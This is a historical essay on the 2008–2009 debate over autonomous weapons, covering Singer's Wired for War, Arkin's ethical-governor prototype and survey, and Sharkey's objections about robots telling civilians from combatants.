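# The early debate on military robots and autonomous weapons, 2008 to 2009

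## Which military robots were in use by 2009, and what did Wired for War say about them?

Military robots are machines that armed forces use to watch, search, carry or fight with no person on board. Some drive on tracks, some fly, and a few travel on or under water. The United States sent thousands of them to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly to scout and deal with bombs, and armed some of the aircraft with missiles. In 2008 and 2009, people began to argue in public about going further and letting these machines choose their own targets. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that software could make robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, thought no machine could make the judgements those laws require. P. W. Singer, an analyst at the Brookings Institution in Washington, brought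 the subject to a wide readership with his book *Wired for War*, published in January 2009. That September, Sharkey and other academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC).

### Who decides to fire

Engineers classify robots by how much a person controls them. *Pandora's Box* (Shay 2010), a paper by a US Army officer at the Naval War College, describes the usual three categories. A person steers a tele-operated robot throughout, watching through its cameras. A semi-autonomous robot leaves the main activities to the operator and automates some of the rest. For example, its motor might stop four inches from a wall, whatever the operator commands. In an autonomous robot, the onboard computer turns sensor data into movement without human intervention.

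Autonomy has a narrower meaning for weapons, because a machine can do a great deal by itself and still leave the killing to a person. The Global Hawk, a large American surveillance aircraft, took off, flew its route and landed by itself after an operator clicked a mouse. An armed aircraft could fly the same way with a human in the loop, meaning that a person makes each decision to use lethal force. An autonomous weapon is one that, once launched or switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Even a simple gun bolted to a wall would qualify if it did this.

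Two rules in the laws of war bear most directly on such a weapon. Discrimination means that attackers may target only combatants and military objects, so they have to be able to tell these from civilians. They also may not attack soldiers who have surrendered or are wounded. Proportionality means that the harm an attack on a lawful target is expected to cause civilians must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (Sharkey, 2009) gives the example of a warship with chaplains and medical staff aboard. Their presence does not by itself make the ship immune, but someone has to weigh their lives against the value of sinking it, and the treaties provide no formula for doing so.

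### The machines in Iraq and Afghanistan

Most ground robots carried no weapon. The PackBot, made by iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, weighed 42 pounds and climbed stairs on tracked flippers. Its main competitor was Foster-Miller's heavier Talon. Bomb-disposal teams drove both robots up to roadside bombs. Singer (2009) wrote in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, an essay published a month after *Wired for War*, that these bombs caused 40 per cent of American troop deaths in Iraq.

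Shay explains why the operator of a ground robot had to stay close. A control signal relayed by satellite takes about a quarter of a second each way. In that half second, a robot moving at a slow walk covers 18 inches, enough to run into a bomb round a corner. Local radio avoids the delay, but concrete and steel weaken the signal so much that in a town the operator had to be within a few dozen yards.

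Crews could fly military drones from the United States. The Predator, 27 feet long, could stay in the air for about 24 hours. It began as a spy plane, and the CIA and the US Air Force armed it with Hellfire missiles after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Singer reports that armed Predators hit some 115 targets in Afghanistan in the first year. The fleet grew from fewer than 10 aircraft in 2001 to about 180 in 2007. The Reaper, its larger successor, carried up to 14 Hellfires. Both aircraft could navigate and search for targets by themselves, but Sharkey, who opposed autonomous weapons, said they had a human in the loop, because a remote operator, typically in Nevada, made the final decision to fire.

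Estimates of the number of robots differ. Singer writes that American forces had none on the ground when they invaded Iraq in 2003, 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. Sharkey, writing at about the same time, put the number at 4,000 to 6,000 for Iraq and Afghanistan together. Shay gives at least 6,000 for both countries, citing the Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*. Neither Singer nor Sharkey explains how the robots were counted. One may have included every robot shipped and the other only those in working order, but this is a guess. The growth from none to several thousand in under six years is not in dispute.

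### Did SWORDS fight?

SWORDS, a Talon with a gun mount in place of its arm, drew the most attention. An operator aimed and fired it by radio or through a fibre-optic cable. Singer calls it the first armed robot designed to roam the battlefield, and writes that it had already served in street patrols, reconnaissance, sniping, checkpoint security and guarding observation posts.

Other accounts confirm only that the robots were used for watching and guarding. The US Army sent three SWORDS to Iraq in the summer of 2007, each armed with a light machine gun. A Foster-Miller executive later told the magazine *National Defense* that army leaders, worried about safety, had placed them in fixed positions behind sandbags. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, which carried the interview, also reports an explanation from Kevin Fahey, who ran the army's ground combat programmes. Fahey said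 a turret had moved without a command. The gun never fired by itself, he said, but "everybody lost confidence in it".

Some of the press then wrongly reported that the army had withdrawn the robots. According to Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn from Iraq, Says Company*, they were still in Iraq in 2008, and the unintended movements had all happened before the machine's safety certification. In a reply to *Popular Mechanics* that Shay reproduces, the army's robotics office said the 3rd Infantry Division had used SWORDS for surveillance and guard duty but had not yet used the gun in combat. Almost a decade later, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that the three robots never moved from their positions and that the army never built the 80 more it had wanted. Singer's list of patrols and sniping seems to describe what the designers had in mind.

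Singer also writes that one unit strapped Claymore mines to the MARCBOT, a $5,000 camera robot the size of a toy truck, and drove it at insurgents hiding in alleys. He does not name the unit or give a date. If his account is right, the first ground robot to kill in these wars was an improvised, remotely controlled weapon.

### The pressure towards autonomy

In 2000 Congress set the goal that one third of the armed forces' aircraft for striking deep behind enemy lines would be unmanned by 2010, and one third of their ground combat vehicles by 2015. Singer traces these goals to Senator John Warner, then chairman of the Armed Services Committee, and to a belief that the public would no longer tolerate casualties. Laird explains in *Evolving U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Unmanned Systems Research, Development, Test, Acquisition* that a later law required that unmanned systems be preferred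 in new programmes, and anyone who wanted to develop a manned system had to certify that an unmanned one could not do the job. Spending on unmanned systems was to rise from $2.8 billion in 2008 to about $4 billion in 2010, nearly all of it for aircraft.

None of this required autonomous weapons, since a person can drive an unmanned vehicle and fire its gun remotely. The reason for wanting more autonomy was manpower. Every ground robot in Iraq needed its own operator, so replacing soldiers with robots would save no soldiers. The US Army's plan for its future brigades, the Future Combat Systems programme, called for 330 unmanned and 300 manned vehicles in each brigade. Its planners wanted one soldier to be able to start a large robot attack on the ground and in the air. Because one soldier cannot steer several robots at once, the machines would have to do more for themselves, and Sharkey expected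 that to include finding and destroying targets.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap* of December 2007 set priorities and funding for the 25 years to 2032. It covered land and sea systems as well as aircraft, while earlier reports had dealt mostly with aircraft, according to *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems*, an official news story from DVIDS. In April 2009 the department replaced it with the roadmap to 2034 from which Shay took her count. An air force "flight plan" reaching to 2047 followed on 18 May, according to the references in SGR's *Automating warfare*.

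Such plans are better evidence of what military planners wanted in 2009 than of what would happen. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* reports that the army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, later conceded that the service would fall well short of the 2015 goal, which had proved too expensive and too technically difficult. The critics were worried about what the planners wanted.

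### What Singer argued

*Wired for War* draws largely on interviews. In the February essay, which covers much of the same ground, Singer quotes robot makers, bomb-disposal soldiers, air force officers, military lawyers and an investigator from Human Rights Watch. The book's central claim is that robotics is "the most important weapons development since the atomic bomb". The first half describes the machines and the research behind them, and the second half covers how they will affect war, politics and law. Singer concludes that they bring advantages on the battlefield along with strategic and legal problems that nobody had planned for.

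Singer dismissed officials' promises to keep a human in the loop as lip service. A Cato Institute review of the book highlights his best evidence, the Aegis defence system on US Navy warships, which had a mode in which it could fire without human authorization. In that mode Aegis fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, so the Navy had already taken, in one narrow setting, a step that people were debating as a matter for the future. Singer expected more systems to operate this way because robots collect more data than operators can absorb, and a robot under fire will need to shoot back before anyone can approve it. Human control also requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam or hack.

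Singer's most serious concern was that robots would make it easier to go to war. The United States had no draft, and most Americans already had little contact with the fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. If most of the losses were also machines rather than soldiers, Singer feared, leaders would feel less restraint and voters would ask fewer questions. This prediction is hard to test because governments rarely go to war for a single reason.

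The essay is more even-handed about how distance affects the people who kill. A remote operator is in no danger and can take time. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect the pilots, who bombed a convoy of refugee buses from that height because they mistook it for Serbian armour. A drone flying low with a good camera might have shown the difference. But Singer also cites the army psychologist Dave Grossman, who found that distance makes killing easier and abuses more likely. An officer who had led a Predator operation said crews easily forgot that there were real people at the other end. Both effects are plausible, but the essay has no data on which is larger.

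Singer begins his discussion of accountability with a 2002 case in which an American F-16 pilot over Afghanistan mistook flashing lights on the ground for enemy fire and dropped a bomb without permission, killing four Canadian soldiers on a training exercise. The hearings found the pilot guilty of dereliction of duty. A navy officer whom Singer quotes could not tell who would be to blame if an autonomous aircraft made the same mistake. It might be the programmers, the squadron's commanding officer, the commander who authorized the aircraft's use, or all of them. Participants in the debate came to call this a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be held responsible.

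Singer thought the law was badly behind. He compares the position with the First World War, when armies used bomber aircraft and chemical shells before anyone had agreed on rules for them. In 2009, he writes, no law said whether autonomous robots could carry lethal weapons, though 43 countries had military robotics programmes. States should either ban such machines soon or work out legal answers, and for the second course he proposes some principles:

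- Robots may use only non-lethal weapons autonomously; firing a lethal one takes a human decision.
- A robot's right to defend itself must be limited. The Pentagon had already argued that its drones could fire first on a radar that was tracking them.
- The people who design, build and use robots must answer for what the machines do, and there should be a clear record of who was responsible at each stage.

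Singer's rule on lethal weapons would make it a requirement, not just a habit, to keep a human in the loop. He does not say how the rule would be upheld under the pressures he describes. Under his principle on accountability, he would prosecute a programmer whose mistake destroys a village, but he does not explain when an honest programming error becomes a crime.

### How reviewers received it

According to Singer's own page for *Wired for War*, the book was a *New York Times* bestseller and a *Financial Times* book of the year, and the US Army, the US Navy and the Royal Air Force put it on their professional reading lists. Major Franklin Rosenblatt, in a review also titled *Wired for War*, called it a masterpiece and recommended it to military lawyers, but thought its real excellence was in the second half. The Cato Institute's reviewer considered it a tour de force.

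The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson was more critical in his review for American Scientist (2009). He complained that Singer spent the first 180 pages promoting the technology like a fairground barker, but he thought the chapter on ethics and international law should be compulsory reading for senior Pentagon officials. His main criticism was that Singer was too credulous. Singer repeats the Pentagon's assurance that a heat-ray weapon does no lasting harm, though much of the research was secret. Singer also praises drones for catching the "bad guy" who slips out of the back of a building, without asking how an operator thousands of miles away knows that the person running is not a frightened civilian. Gusterson blamed the choice of interviewees, who came overwhelmingly from the armed forces and the robotics business. The chapter on roboticists who refuse military money is the shortest in the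 book.

The SWORDS episode supports Gusterson. Singer wrote in his essay that the robots patrolled streets, although reports that they were sitting behind sandbags had been in print for months. The error does little to weaken Singer's legal and political argument, which is about machines that did not yet exist.

### An early survey of opinion

Singer had mostly asked insiders. Arkin, who was then designing software to keep an armed robot within the laws of war, had already sought a wider range of views. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) reports their online survey, funded by the US Army Research Office. They asked respondents about three cases: a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including decisions to use lethal force. They received 430 usable responses.

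On average across six roles, from reconnaissance to direct combat, 85 per cent of respondents accepted the use of a human soldier, 73 per cent a robot controlled by a soldier and 51 per cent an autonomous robot. When the question mentioned taking human life, the figures fell to 68, 56 and 33 per cent. An autonomous robot was acceptable to 85 per cent for reconnaissance but to only 30 per cent for crowd control. Most respondents already shared Singer's gravest concern, with 69 per cent expecting robots to make wars easier to start and 5 per cent expecting them to make wars harder to start.

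The sample cannot show what share of any population held these views. People volunteered after seeing notices in robotics newsletters, on discussion boards, in a few magazines or on Arkin's own web page, and 54 per cent of them had experience of robotics research. When the researchers wrote to 268 state legislators and members of Congress from Georgia and Oregon, 13 replied. Moshkina and Arkin acknowledge these limits and call most of their results descriptive. They also noticed that many of the people who quit the survey did so when they reached the questions about lethal roles, probably out of discomfort. If so, the people most opposed were the most likely to drop out, and the acceptance figures are too high even for the kind of person who volunteered.

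The comparison between the three cases is more reliable, because the same people judged all of them and the researchers varied the order of the questions. Acceptance fell as control passed from the soldier to the machine among roboticists, soldiers, policymakers and the general public. Moshkina and Arkin describe the roboticists in detail in a separate paper. Of that group, 89 per cent were men, and those raised in the United States were more willing than the others to accept soldiers and robots of every kind.

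The survey's wording limits what even this comparison can show. Respondents had to picture an autonomous robot "operating under the same rules of engagement as for a human soldier", meaning the same orders on when it may use force. In the questions about taking life, the robot acted in line with the laws of war. Half the sample accepted a robot that obeys the rules, but respondents had to assume that one could be built, which Arkin and Sharkey disagreed about.

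## Why did Arkin think robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers, and how would his ethical governor work?

Arkin thought engineers could eventually build the law-abiding robot that his survey described, and that it would behave better in war than human soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a 2010 article that draws mainly on his 2009 book, he measured robots against human soldiers and did not expect perfection. He thought the research was worth pursuing because even an imperfect robot would save civilian lives if it broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do.

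Arkin limited his claim that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, a magazine article from spring 2009, he wrote that the key word was "ultimately". His robots would handle narrow tactical situations and would not replace soldiers one for one. They would have to be able to refuse an unethical order. He argued that robots should stay off the battlefield if engineers could not make them obey the same laws as people.

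Arkin had taken Department of Defense funding since the start of his career. In an interview with Ubois in about 2007, he described a video that had made him think harder about where the work was going. The crew of an Apache helicopter, a mile or two from their targets, fired on suspected insurgents who were planting a roadside bomb. Arkin considered the first two killings legitimate. After a command from a superior officer, the crew then killed another person, who was apparently already wounded, and Arkin thought this came close to violating the Geneva Conventions. A robot could have been used in the attack, though none was. At about the same time, he was invited to the first international workshop on robot ethics, in Sanremo.

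Arkin thought autonomous weapons were coming because the pace of fighting would leave remote operators too little time to decide. Shortly before his book came out, he wrote that he did not advocate using robots as weapons and wanted national and international discussion of them, even if it led to a ban. In the Ubois interview, he compared himself with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had refused military money. Arkin admired Wiener's stance but believed Wiener had lost his influence because of it, so he chose to work with the armed forces.

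### Six reasons to expect better conduct

Arkin gave the same six reasons in both articles:

- A robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether someone is armed may shoot first to stay alive. A robot can wait, and its commander can sacrifice it.
- Robots will eventually carry sensors that observe a battlefield better than people can, such as radar that penetrates walls and detectors for sound and ground vibration.
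- Engineers can leave out the fear, anger and frustration that push soldiers towards crimes.
- People under stress tend to fit new information into what they already believe and to ignore the rest. Arkin cites this "scenario fulfillment" as a probable factor in the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot need not have the same weakness.
- A robot can combine information from more sources, and far faster, before it fires.
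- In a mixed team, a robot can watch how everyone behaves and report violations. Its presence alone might improve the soldiers' conduct.

Some of these reasons support autonomous weapons better than others. Arkin's point about fear and self-preservation is sound, because a machine has neither unless someone builds them in. He was only predicting better sensors and faster processing, and these would also help a human operator. A robot could report on the soldiers it works with without being armed.

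### The survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin's argument depends as much on how badly soldiers behave as on how well robots might behave. His main evidence was a report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on the mental health of troops in Iraq, the first in its series to cover battlefield ethics. The army's news release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), states that the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006.

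About 10 per cent of the soldiers and Marines surveyed reported mistreating noncombatants. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of the whole group thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Just under 10 per cent said their unit modified its rules of engagement to get the mission done. More than a quarter had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite having received ethics training.

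Arkin called the findings disturbing, but they support his case less than they seem to. "Mistreating" meant damaging property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking someone. It did not include unlawful killing, which his software was meant to prevent. The figures on reporting comrades also look less bleak when stated positively. Time later wrote that 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines said they would report a killing or injury. The rest may include people who were undecided as well as people who would have kept quiet.

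Troops may also approve of acts they don't commit. *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of Marines accepted torture if it would save a comrade's life. The acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, replied that the troops were not acting on those thoughts.

The survey result that best supports Arkin is that troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as the others to mistreat noncombatants. Losing a member of their unit was also associated with more violations. A robot would feel neither anger nor grief. The survey team recommended better training, but Arkin concluded that even trained people could not realistically be expected to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of a battlefield.

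He also cited a study of Vietnam veterans in which all the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had either seen atrocities or taken part in killing noncombatants. The figures combine witnesses and killers, so they can't be used to work out how many soldiers broke the law. Arkin's list of reasons for war crimes includes revenge, frustration and inexperience, but also unclear orders and pressure for a high body count. The last two come from commanders, who would also command the robots.

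Arkin notes that of 400 American soldiers of the Second World War who were interviewed, only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the chance. He uses this to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters. But the example also counts against his case for robots, because reluctance to kill protects people and a robot would not have it.

### The project and its four parts

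The Army Research Office funded Arkin's work for three years from 2006. According to *Lethality and Autonomous Robots* (Arkin and Moshkina), the project's two original tasks were to conduct the opinion survey and to develop an "artificial conscience" that would hold a robot to the laws of war. The grant paid for only a tenth of Arkin's time and half the time of three graduate students, with some help from an undergraduate, according to the final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin 2009).

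Arkin first described the design in a 117-page technical report in 2007. Three conference papers on its philosophy, mathematics and architecture followed in early 2008. His team reported on working prototypes in 2009, and his book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, came out that May. Sharkey endorsed the book as a "must read", although he disagreed with Arkin about the value of an artificial conscience.

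The design has four parts. Ethical behavioural control builds legal limits into the routines that generate the robot's actions, so that it proposes fewer unlawful ones. The ethical governor checks every lethal action the robot still proposes and blocks those that break its coded rules. The ethical adaptor restricts the robot's weapons after an attack does more harm than expected. The responsibility advisor shows operators before a mission what they are taking responsibility for, as Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. The team demonstrated prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the advisor.

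### How the governor decides

Arkin named the governor after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the robot's controller, which selects its actions, and the actuators, which move the machine and release its weapons. Because the governor is a separate component, engineers could in principle add it to an existing robot.

When the controller proposes an attack, the governor first turns information from the robot's sensors, the mission orders and any outside intelligence into simple statements, such as that the target is an enemy convoy, that it is inside the area where the mission allows attacks, or that it is close to a hospital. The governor produces new statements each time the controller proposes an action.

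It then compares them with its stored rules. Each rule is a prohibition or an obligation, with a description for human readers and a logical condition for the machine. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires permission from two people. Rules of engagement, which can forbid an attack or require one, go into short-term memory because they change with the mission. Operators can switch individual rules on or off.

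The check runs in a fixed order:

1. Someone must have authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the target must have some military value.
2. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. The required level is set before the mission. If the robot falls short, it can move to get a better view.
3. Every active prohibition must be false. A single true one blocks the attack.
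4. At least one active obligation must be true. If none is, the robot holds its fire.
5. The governor must find a way to attack that causes no more civilian harm than the target's value allows.

If an attack fails to satisfy a rule, the governor blocks it and reports which rule to the robot's planning software, which can inform the human commander. The robot is supposed to treat a target who has surrendered or been wounded as a noncombatant and call friendly forces to take them prisoner.

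The fourth step makes the governor stricter than the law, because Arkin's robot may fire only when its orders require it to. Under the law, a soldier can choose whether to attack many lawful targets. The step removes some of the machine's discretion, but whoever writes the obligations decides in advance which kinds of target the robot must attack.

### Putting a number on proportionality

Proportionality is harder to code, because the law gives no formula for it. Arkin's team supplied one. They scored military necessity, meaning the military value of attacking a target, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and used a table to set how much collateral damage each score would justify:

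| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The team invented these values for the demonstration and did not propose them for use in war. In a real system, people would have to make the moral judgements about how much harm counts as "low" and how much a target is worth, and the governor would apply them.

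The program estimates the harm from an attack using each weapon's blast radius and what the robot knows about its surroundings. The weapon figures were invented too. In these figures, the GBU-12, a 500-pound guided bomb, had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and put civilians at risk within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and put civilians at risk within 20 feet.

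The program starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that does the least damage without breaking a prohibition. If that damage is acceptable under the table, the search ends. Otherwise the program tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later account of the work, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner traced the aim to the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that attackers must try to reduce harm to civilians as well as avoid targeting them. The published search follows this principle only in part, because once it finds that a large bomb falls within the permitted limit, it does not check whether a smaller weapon would spare all the civilians.

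### The cemetery and the convoy

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's robot simulator. A simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew a set route to look for enemy forces. It could attack them only inside two designated areas, and the targets had a military necessity of 2. The researchers had the controller propose an attack on every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

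In the first scenario, which Arkin's team modelled loosely on a real event, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The group is inside a permitted area and the robot has identified it, so the controller proposes an attack. But the governor's rules count a cemetery as a cultural landmark and prohibit attacking a target near one, so the governor blocks the attack and reports why.

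The governor would have blocked an attack on the same soldiers even if they had been using the cemetery as a camp, so the humane-looking outcome does not depend on the funeral. The coded rule also differs from the law printed beside it. The law, as the researchers summarize it, protects cultural property from attack, while their logical condition rules out attacking any identified target close to that property. The coded rule is more cautious, but it shows that turning a law into code can change what it covers.

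In a harder scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition initially rules out an attack, and one obligation applies, that the robot must engage enemy convoys. The governor therefore checks proportionality and searches for a place to drop a GBU-12.

Releasing the bomb at some points would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. Releasing it at others would damage the apartment building, which would be too much harm for a target of this value. No release point removes the danger to civilians entirely. The governor finds one that spares both buildings and allows the attack, even though people in the taxi may die.

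A Hellfire missile has a much smaller blast and might have spared the taxi, but it would have been far less likely to destroy the convoy. The program did not have to evaluate that tradeoff because the bomb had already passed its checks.

### When the estimate is wrong

The ethical adaptor deals with attacks that turn out worse than the governor predicted. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it can observe with the governor's estimate. If the difference is large enough, the program adds to a running total that Arkin's team called guilt, though they stressed that the robot feels nothing. As the total rises, the program switches off the most destructive weapons first. When the total reaches a set maximum, the program disables all weapons until people have reviewed the mission, although an operator may be able to override this.

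Arkin and colleagues give an example in which a bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building, and the robot had predicted neither. The robot's guilt is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75, against a maximum of 100. The two deaths add 1 each. The 50 and the 25 are penalties for underestimating the casualties and the damage to buildings, and the 0.75 reflects a mission of medium importance. A more important mission would have a lower multiplier, so the same deaths would produce less guilt.

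The researchers chose these weights arbitrarily as well. They gave a friendly casualty infinite weight, so one would have disabled every weapon at once.

### What the simulation took for granted

The prototype showed that a computer can check a proposed attack against coded rules, and search for a less harmful way to carry it out, once it has the facts. In MissionLab the simulator supplied those facts, so the drone did not have to work out from a camera image that the people in the cemetery were soldiers, or that a building was a hospital. Arkin's team called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption" of the research, and later described it as beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected better sensors, faster computers and shared battlefield data to solve the problem eventually.

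The final report lists no test in which soldiers faced the same scenarios as the governor, so the project did not measure whether the governor would do better than soldiers. Arkin called the claim that it would a research hypothesis and described his results as very preliminary. In the conclusions of his 2007 report, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin named four "daunting problems" still to solve, including how to turn treaties into code and how to assign responsibility. He published the list again in 2010 with a fifth problem, how to tell combatants from noncombatants.

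## Why did Sharkey and others think it would not work, and what did Arkin reply?

Arkin had left other engineers to solve the problem of telling soldiers from civilians. Sharkey thought nobody was close to solving it, and worried that armed forces would deploy autonomous weapons anyway.

British television viewers knew Sharkey as the chief judge on *Robot Wars*. He had worked in artificial intelligence for about 30 years when he came across the American plans for autonomous weapons in early 2007. He then spent six months reading US Air Force documents, according to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009). The Guardian published his article "Robot wars are a reality" in August 2007.

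On 27 February 2008 Sharkey gave a keynote talk at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. His university's press release, *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008), reports his warning of an international robot arms race. He also expected terrorists to copy the technology, since a small drone with GPS and an autopilot cost about £250 to make. New Scientist carried Arkin's response the same day, which CounterVortex reproduces in *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"*. Arkin said Sharkey was right to be concerned, but still believed robots would ultimately perform better than people.

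After a blogger on military technology criticized the talk, Sharkey wrote him a long reply, which Keller (2008) printed in *Another view*. Sharkey said he worried about "dumb autonomous robots", but was not against the military and had no problem with robots that kept a human in the loop. He examined the published American plans in *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom* (2008) and published *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (2008) on the same subject in the journal Science that December. His argument changed little between the talk and his press briefing of August 2009.

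### Telling a civilian from a fighter

Sharkey wrote in 2009 that a robot's cameras, lasers, sonar and heat sensors might establish that something is a human being, but not much else. Laboratory systems could recognize faces, but not on people moving about in real time. British teenagers were already hiding from surveillance cameras by wearing hoods.

Sharkey would not have been satisfied with better sensors, because a programmer also has to specify what the machine should look for. The instruction "If civilian, do not shoot" is usable only if the computer has a definition of a civilian. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian is anyone who does not belong to one of the listed categories of combatant, and anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A robot could follow that rule by holding its fire whenever it was unsure, much as Arkin proposed. But insurgents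 wear no uniform, so in a war against them the robot would be unsure about almost everyone.

Sharkey accepted that robots might do no worse than ordinary bombing if every enemy wore a clearly marked uniform. But against insurgents, a soldier has to work out what people intend, often from subtle cues. Sharkey's examples were children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. The mourners might well be lawful targets, since fighters do not become civilians by attending a funeral. He argued that a person can see why shooting would be wrong in these situations, but nobody can list all such situations in advance.

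Sharkey's best-known example was a reply to a US Navy proposal that machines should target only other machines and leave people to target people. In a newsletter article in winter 2008, he objected that a robot cannot aim at a rifle without also aiming at the person holding it. He added that a robot may not recognize a rifle, and so could shoot a child who held out her ice cream to share with it.

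Sharkey compared the planned robots with an existing weapon, the BLU-108. This submunition parachutes towards the ground until a sensor fires a rocket that spins it back upwards. It then throws out four warheads, each of which uses an infrared sensor to detect hot objects, such as vehicles, and a laser to measure their profile. The warheads are already autonomous weapons, since they choose what to hit, but they cannot tell a tank from a bus. He argued that the BLU-108 stays within the law only because a person decides where to drop it, and it reaches no further than 820 feet in any direction.

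Sharkey thought that for the next 25 years robots would discriminate no better than the BLU-108 submunition, while roaming as far as their fuel or batteries allowed. In 2008 the US Air Force asked companies for submunitions that could "reacquire" a moving target. Sharkey imagined one following a truck as the truck overtook a school bus, and then locking on to the bus instead.

The comparison also helps Arkin, because it shows that a weapon with very crude discrimination can be lawful if people confine it to the right place. Sharkey conceded that armed forces could treat robots restricted to a "kill box" like a bombing mission. Arkin similarly told New Scientist that his robots would be "more like dogs", which handlers use for special jobs, and said he was concentrating on wars between armies, where the law gives clear guidance. But the cemetery and roadside-bomb cases that his team used both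 involved insurgents.

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report funded by the US Office of Naval Research, defended Arkin's standard of comparison. They imagined a girl chasing a ball towards a robot in a building known to harbour terrorists. A frightened soldier might shoot her, they argued, and a robot without fear might be less likely to. They added that doing no worse than soldiers might be good enough for the time being. This is a reply to some critics, who demanded perfection, but not to Sharkey, because a lack of fear helps only if the robot can recognize a girl with a ball. Lin and colleagues ranked discrimination among the most urgent problems, and suggested confining armed robots to kill boxes or giving them only non-lethal weapons at first.

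Sharkey was right about the machines of 2009, and Arkin did not claim otherwise. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, later wrote that Arkin's governor could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. The remaining dispute was whether engineers could ever give a robot that ability. Sharkey's arguments do not prove that they can't. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposed these weapons on other grounds, came to a similar conclusion in a later paper, *Robots and respect*. He thought using them against insurgents or in cities was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, but found no proof that they are inherently incapable of discrimination.

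### The fifty-year forecast

Sharkey believed that artificial intelligence was 50 years away from reliably telling friend from foe, according to Nathan's *The art of war*, an undated column in The Engineer. He probably said this around the time of the 2009 briefing, which would put the date at around 2059.

He was more pessimistic in his 2012 article, where he expected only limited discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, within the next fifty years. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be beyond computation, though he allowed that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind. He did not derive the fifty-year figure from any measured rate of progress, so it is best read as an expert's judgment that greater capability would not come soon.

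Some of the evidence behind the pessimism is now out of date. Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots* noted in 2008 that computers could not pick out a cow in a barnyard scene. Image-recognition software now does that routinely. In the war in Ukraine, an operator can select a target on a screen, and software can steer the drone into it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Manufacturers also offer drones that search for military vehicles by themselves.

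These are advances in finding and following objects, but they leave much of Sharkey's problem unsolved. When the operator selects the target, the operator still has to tell civilians from fighters. Looking for tanks is closer to what the BLU-108 does than to deciding whether a man with a spade is burying a bomb or a relative. There is little public evidence on how often such systems mistake civilians for fighters. Hit rates don't measure this, because an accurate strike on the wrong person still counts as a hit.

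### Weighing civilian lives

Even a robot that recognized every civilian would have to decide how many of them an attack may endanger. Sharkey objected that no programmer could work from the law's word "excessive", because there is no agreed measure of how many bystanders' lives killing one insurgent is worth, least of all when the bystanders are children.

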